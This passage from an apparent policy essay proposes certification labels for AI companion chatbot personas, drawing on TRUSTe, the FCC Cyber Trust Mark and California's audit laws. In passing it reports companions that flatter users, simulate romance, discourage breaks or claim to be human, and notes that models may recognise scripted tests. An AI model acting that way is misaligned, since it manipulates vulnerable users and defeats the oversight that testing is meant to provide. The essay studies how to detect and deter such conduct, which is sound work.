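times as likely as a good one to carry the seal. Suppose that makers of manipulative companions are three times as likely to apply as other makers, because they have more need of reassurance, and that every good companion passes. The tester would have to fail two-thirds of the manipulative ones just to make the seal uninformative, and more than that to make it useful.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous. On average, 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and every site that did had to make changes first. These figures do not answer Edelman's point, because TRUSTe could have turned away 12% of applicants and still certified many bad ones. A better defense is that TRUSTe and Edelman were measuring different things. TRUSTe's standards concerned informed choice about the use of personal information, and a site could offer that while being unsafe in other ways. Edelman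 also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even so, a visitor who took the seal to mean "this site is safe" would have been misled, and a user could easily read "certified companion" the same way.

In the federal case, the FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe failed to carry out more than 1,000 annual reviews, although it said on its website that it reviewed every company with a seal each year. It had also let websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each review it allegedly missed. Under the final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, TRUSTe may not misrepresent how it certifies companies,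 what kind of company it is or who takes part in its programs.

The site kept its seal even when a review was skipped, so visitors saw no difference. A persona's seal should disappear unless the certifier renews it. The certifier could host the label on its own server, with the date of the last test, and the chatbot's menu could load it from there. Everyone could then see when a review had been missed, and the provider would have a reason to complain about it.

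### The Cyber Trust Mark

The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary security label for connected household devices such as cameras and baby monitors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the program in March 2024 and left the daily work to private companies, called label administrators, under one lead administrator. More than two and a half years later, the label has not reached shoppers, though this arrangement could have combined the authority of a public agency with the speed of private companies.

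The FCC chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, as lead administrator of its cyber label program and conditionally approved 11 label administrators, according to an FCC notice (2026). In June 2025 it paused the program over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that UL stepped down on 19 December. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity adviser in the Biden White House, had argued that the FCC could simply require UL to test devices outside China. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as UL's replacement on 13 April 2026 in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026).

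In late October, Olivia Trusty, the FCC commissioner in charge of the rollout, hoped products with the Cyber Trust Mark would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC is still deciding some basic rules. It has proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, and it is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home cameras and products marketed to children (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). The public can comment until 23 December.

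The concern about China may have been reasonable, but the program could not continue while the FCC investigated it. A persona program with several testers of equal standing could lose one without stopping. Because of the delay, nobody yet knows whether the mark works, including whether shoppers will understand it and whether the makers of insecure cameras will seek it more eagerly than others, as Edelman found with TRUSTe.

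### California's audit laws

California has gone furthest towards outside checks on chatbots. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three laws that affect who may do the checking.

| Law | Main requirement | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Risk assessments and independent audits of companion chatbots that children can use | Assessments from 1 July 2027, first audits by 1 January 2029 |
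| AB 1405 | A public registry of AI auditors, which they must join to offer audits of compliance with state law | From 1 January 2029 |
| SB 813 | State recognition of expert verifiers, whom AI companies may hire if they wish | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |

The first law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

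The law requires providers to take reasonable measures to prevent certain behaviors when the user is a child, and many of these behaviors could be rows on a persona label. They include simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively, claiming to be human or conscious, and suggesting that the child needs to buy something to maintain the relationship. Juno's sulking would probably count as discouraging breaks. A provider can owe up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

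Users will learn less from the audits than this list suggests. An auditor's report must state whether the provider has policies for meeting each requirement and has followed them, and it must cover the testing behind the provider's safeguards. The law does not require a figure for how often any behavior occurs. The provider sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a "high-level" one on its website, but the attorney general can get the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Legislature describes a yearly public report by the attorney general and a process for giving researchers anonymized audit data, but the final law has neither. A parent may therefore learn that an auditor found the safeguards adequate without learning how often they failed.

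Providers hire their own auditors, as websites hired TRUSTe, which creates a conflict of interest. AB 1405 addresses this by barring registered auditors from auditing a company in which they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bans them from taking one only during the audit, so the prospect of a job afterwards could still influence an auditor.

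Participation in California's SB 813 is voluntary. The state will designate verifiers with proven expertise and can withdraw the designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor work. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The state must publish a statement that it endorses no AI system, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A provider could still advertise that a state-designated body had verified its companion, and many users would presumably take that as state approval.

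The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, told lawmakers that a registry was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards, and that it would encourage audits of doubtful quality. A supporter compared AI audits to audits of company accounts, but the comparison helps Bennett's case more, because accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue, while researchers still disagree about what counts as flattery. However, the registry does not open until 2029, and SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on standards before then. Bennett's objection will still hold if those groups produce no standards that can be used for companion chatbots.

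Other proposals have included audits. A California ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), proposed independent audits of child safety, with reports sent to the state. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly calls for an audit every two years, a public summary, and a yearly report of figures to the attorney general.

### Publishing yearly figures

According to the California Legislature, the state's SB 243 already requires companion chatbot providers to report to the Office of Suicide Prevention on how they handle suicidal users, and the office posts the data online.

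Yearly totals are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose two companion chatbots each refer users to a crisis line 10,000 times in a year. The first has ten million users and the second has one million, so the second makes ten times as many referrals per user. It may attract more people in distress, be better at detecting distress, or show the hotline to anyone who says they had a bad day. A useful figure would be the share of conversations mentioning self-harm in which the chatbot responded well, which someone would have to estimate by grading a sample of conversations.

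One advantage of figures from real use over audits and laboratory tests is that they include every user's memories, settings and habits. If a law required all providers to report rates instead of totals, using the same definitions, certifiers could compare their own test results with those rates.

### When a label should lapse

A label has to identify the model version and system prompt it covers, or nobody can tell when it should lapse. Providers may not want to publish their prompts, but they could publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. An auditor with access to the system could then confirm that the prompt in use is the tested one. Outsiders would still have to trust the provider or the auditor.

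Different changes need different responses.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model or further training, even if the training is for another preset | The label lapses until a full retest |
| An edited system prompt | The same, or a quick comparison for a very small edit |
| A change to memory or to the length of chats | A retest with long chats and with memory on |
| A new safety filter | A retest of the behaviors it affects, and of refusals |
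| A new name, picture or description | A new test of what readers expect |

Adam's Law has a looser rule. A provider must do a new risk assessment before any update that "materially changes" a companion's functionality or performance, but it needs a new audit only if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. A rule that depends on the provider's own forecast would probably not have triggered an audit of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because OpenAI would presumably not have released the update if it had expected that effect.

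A stricter rule that made every change wait for a certifier could also do harm. A provider that discovered its companion encouraging self-harm might have to leave the fault in place for weeks. It would be better to let providers release changes at once and have the label read "Not yet retested" until new results arrive. Users would have less information during that time, but they would know this from the label.

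Some changes will go unannounced, but regular small tests can catch the larger ones. Suppose Friendly is labelled as going along with mistaken users in 30 of 100 relevant chats. Every day, a tester draws 50 different situations at random from a large pool, runs them, and raises an alarm if Friendly goes along with the user in 25 or more.

| True rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait for an alarm |
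|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0.24% | About 14 months |
| 40% | 9.8% | About 10 days |
| 50% | 56% | About 2 days |

The test would rarely raise false alarms, and it would detect a jump to 50% before most users had noticed anything. Outsiders could run it through ordinary accounts, much as Vasilyev did twice a day with political questions. It would work less well for rare behavior, and models may recognize scripted tests, so the certifier should also grade a random sample of real conversations. If the certifier asked users for permission, the sample would leave out the most private chats. The provider could instead run the certifier's grader on its own servers and release only the counts, but then the certifier would need a way to check that the provider had not left out any conversations.

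Complaints can't be used to estimate how often a persona departs from its label, because most people never complain and a few complain constantly. But they can help testers find situations they didn't think of. If ten users report that Friendly turns cold when they mention a new partner, the tester can add that situation to the next test. Adam's Law requires providers to let third parties report incidents involving children, and the attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints by 2028. The certifier should see both kinds of report, since the provider could otherwise withhold the ones it receives.

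The label also needs an expiry date, in case the other safeguards fail. The periods in existing schemes look too long for chatbots. TRUSTe promised a review every year, Adam's Law requires an audit every two years, and the FCC has proposed a three-year period for household devices. DeepSeek released ten successive versions under one model name in 19 months. At that pace, a three-year certificate would cover about 19 releases. A more sensible limit for a persona would be three months, or less if the provider changes the model sooner.

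### What memory and custom instructions rule out

Even an up-to-date label on an unchanged model covers only the settings that someone tested. ChatGPT's menus alone allow hundreds of combinations, and users can write anything in their custom instructions. No certifier can guarantee how the Friendly persona will respond to someone who has told it never to disagree, or to someone whose saved memories include two years of arguments with a sister.

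A certifier could still make three more modest statements. It could give the rates for a new account with memory and custom instructions off, as the specimen label does. It could also test a few dozen common setups and report the worst result, such as "up to 45 in 100 with the settings we tried". And it could certify that certain settings cannot switch off a protection, for example that no custom instruction can make a companion claim to be human. Testers would have to try hard to break the protection before the certifier could say this, and even if they all failed, that would not prove the protection can't be broken.

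The chatbot's menu could then show a warning when users leave the tested conditions. For example, if someone picks Friendly and adds the custom instruction "always back me up", the warning could appear under the label and state that the figures may not apply. This would be easy to build because the provider's software can detect that custom instructions exist without judging what they say. But the warning would also appear for many harmless instructions, and people would learn to ignore it unless the provider limited it to instructions about agreement, romance or similar subjects.

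Adam's Law happens to make children's accounts easier to certify. By default, a companion cannot draw on a child's earlier conversations, send push notifications or let a session last longer than an hour, and only a parent can change these settings. A tester can therefore reproduce most of what a typical child's account does, and knows roughly how long the test chats should be. However, users aged 16 and 17 may resume a stored conversation another day, so a single chat can grow well past an hour. If a parent turns memory on, the results no longer apply. For users aged 16 and over, the law requires safeguards before a provider offers memory by default, because memory could weaken the companion's other protections. That worry is reasonable for adults too, but their accounts have no such defaults.

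### Platforms with millions of characters

Character.AI's users have written millions of characters and can rewrite their own at any time. There are three ways to deal with so many.

Labelling every character in full is impractical. Testing the three million characters that Lee and Joseph collected would take about 7.8 billion conversations, at 435 per character for each of six behaviors, and an author could make a label obsolete by editing one line. A platform could instead run a much shorter automatic test whenever an author publishes or edits a character. At twenty conversations per character, testing all three million once would take 60 million conversations. This test would catch a character that flirts with everyone, but it would miss one that flirts in 2% of chats about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

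A certifier could save work by testing only a random sample of characters. If it tested 1,000 and none broke a rule, the true share of rule-breakers could still be about 0.3%, or 9,000 out of three million. That result would be a fair basis for judging the platform, but users could learn almost nothing from it about a particular character, because characters on the same platform differ so much. A random sample would also consist mostly of characters that hardly anybody uses, and a fault matters far more in a character as popular as Character.AI's "Therapist" than in one that five people have tried. The certifier should therefore draw a second sample in proportion to use.

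The third approach is to certify limits that no character may exceed, whatever its author wrote. The platform would enforce them outside the characters, for instance with a filter that checks every reply before the user sees it. A certifier could then concentrate on trying to get forbidden replies past the filter, using the characters most likely to cause trouble and some worse ones it wrote itself. The certificate would stay valid when characters were edited, until the filter or the model changed.

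Limits are useful for preventing behavior that nobody should encounter, such as a character telling a child it is human or a "therapist" giving out a plan for stopping medication. They are less useful for choosing between characters, since a gentle companion and a cruel one might both stay within them. Limits can also fail, as when Grok's separation of its adult companions from Good Rudi broke down in long conversations.

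Adam's Law lets a provider cover a "comparable set" of companions with one risk assessment and one audit, but it does not define "comparable". A platform could argue that all its characters are comparable because they share a model and a filter. That would support auditing their shared limits once, but not treating a homework tutor and a jealous boyfriend as a single product.

A large platform should probably certify its limits, fully label the few thousand characters that account for most conversations, and mark the rest "Not individually tested". Authors who want more than that for a new character could ask for a test. The platform should pay for it, because most authors write characters for fun and earn nothing from them.

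### Cost and small developers

Testing is fairly cheap for a large provider. A full test of ChatGPT's seven styles would take about 18,000 conversations, which would cost $1,800 if running and grading each one costs 10 cents. Having people check 400 conversations for each style would add about $23,000, if each check takes ten minutes and the checkers earn $50 an hour.

A small developer with a single persona would pay about $500 to test it against the default and $3,300 for the human checks. If it changed its model every two months and retested each time, it would spend roughly $23,000 a year, excluding the certifier's fee. A company with a dozen employees could probably afford that, but a student with a hobby project could not. Small developers mostly build on larger companies' models, so those companies could take on some of the cost. If the model's provider published results for the model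 without a persona, the developer would need to test only what its own instructions add. Certifiers could also publish a free set of practice situations and keep the real ones secret, so that small developers could estimate their results before paying for a test.

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 draft of the auditor registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). AB 1405 provides for registration fees, which auditors will probably pass on to the companies they audit.

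Adam's Law exempts providers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from the audits until 2032, though they must still assess risks and publish a child safety policy. That threshold is very high for this market. The winning bid for Character.AI's platform was just over $32 million, so its revenue is probably far below $500 million, and the new owner may avoid the audits anyway if it allows no children. Companies that run general assistants are the most likely to face an audit, while many specialized companion apps will not need one for years.

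Testing requirements would be better based on users than on revenue, because the number of users better reflects how many people a false label can mislead. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users, and a free companion can reach that many people while earning very little. A developer with fewer than 10,000 monthly users could publish its own figures on a standard form, and one with more than a million would need an outside tester. Each year, the certifier could audit a random tenth of the developers in between. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the body that runs the scheme would assign the tester, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
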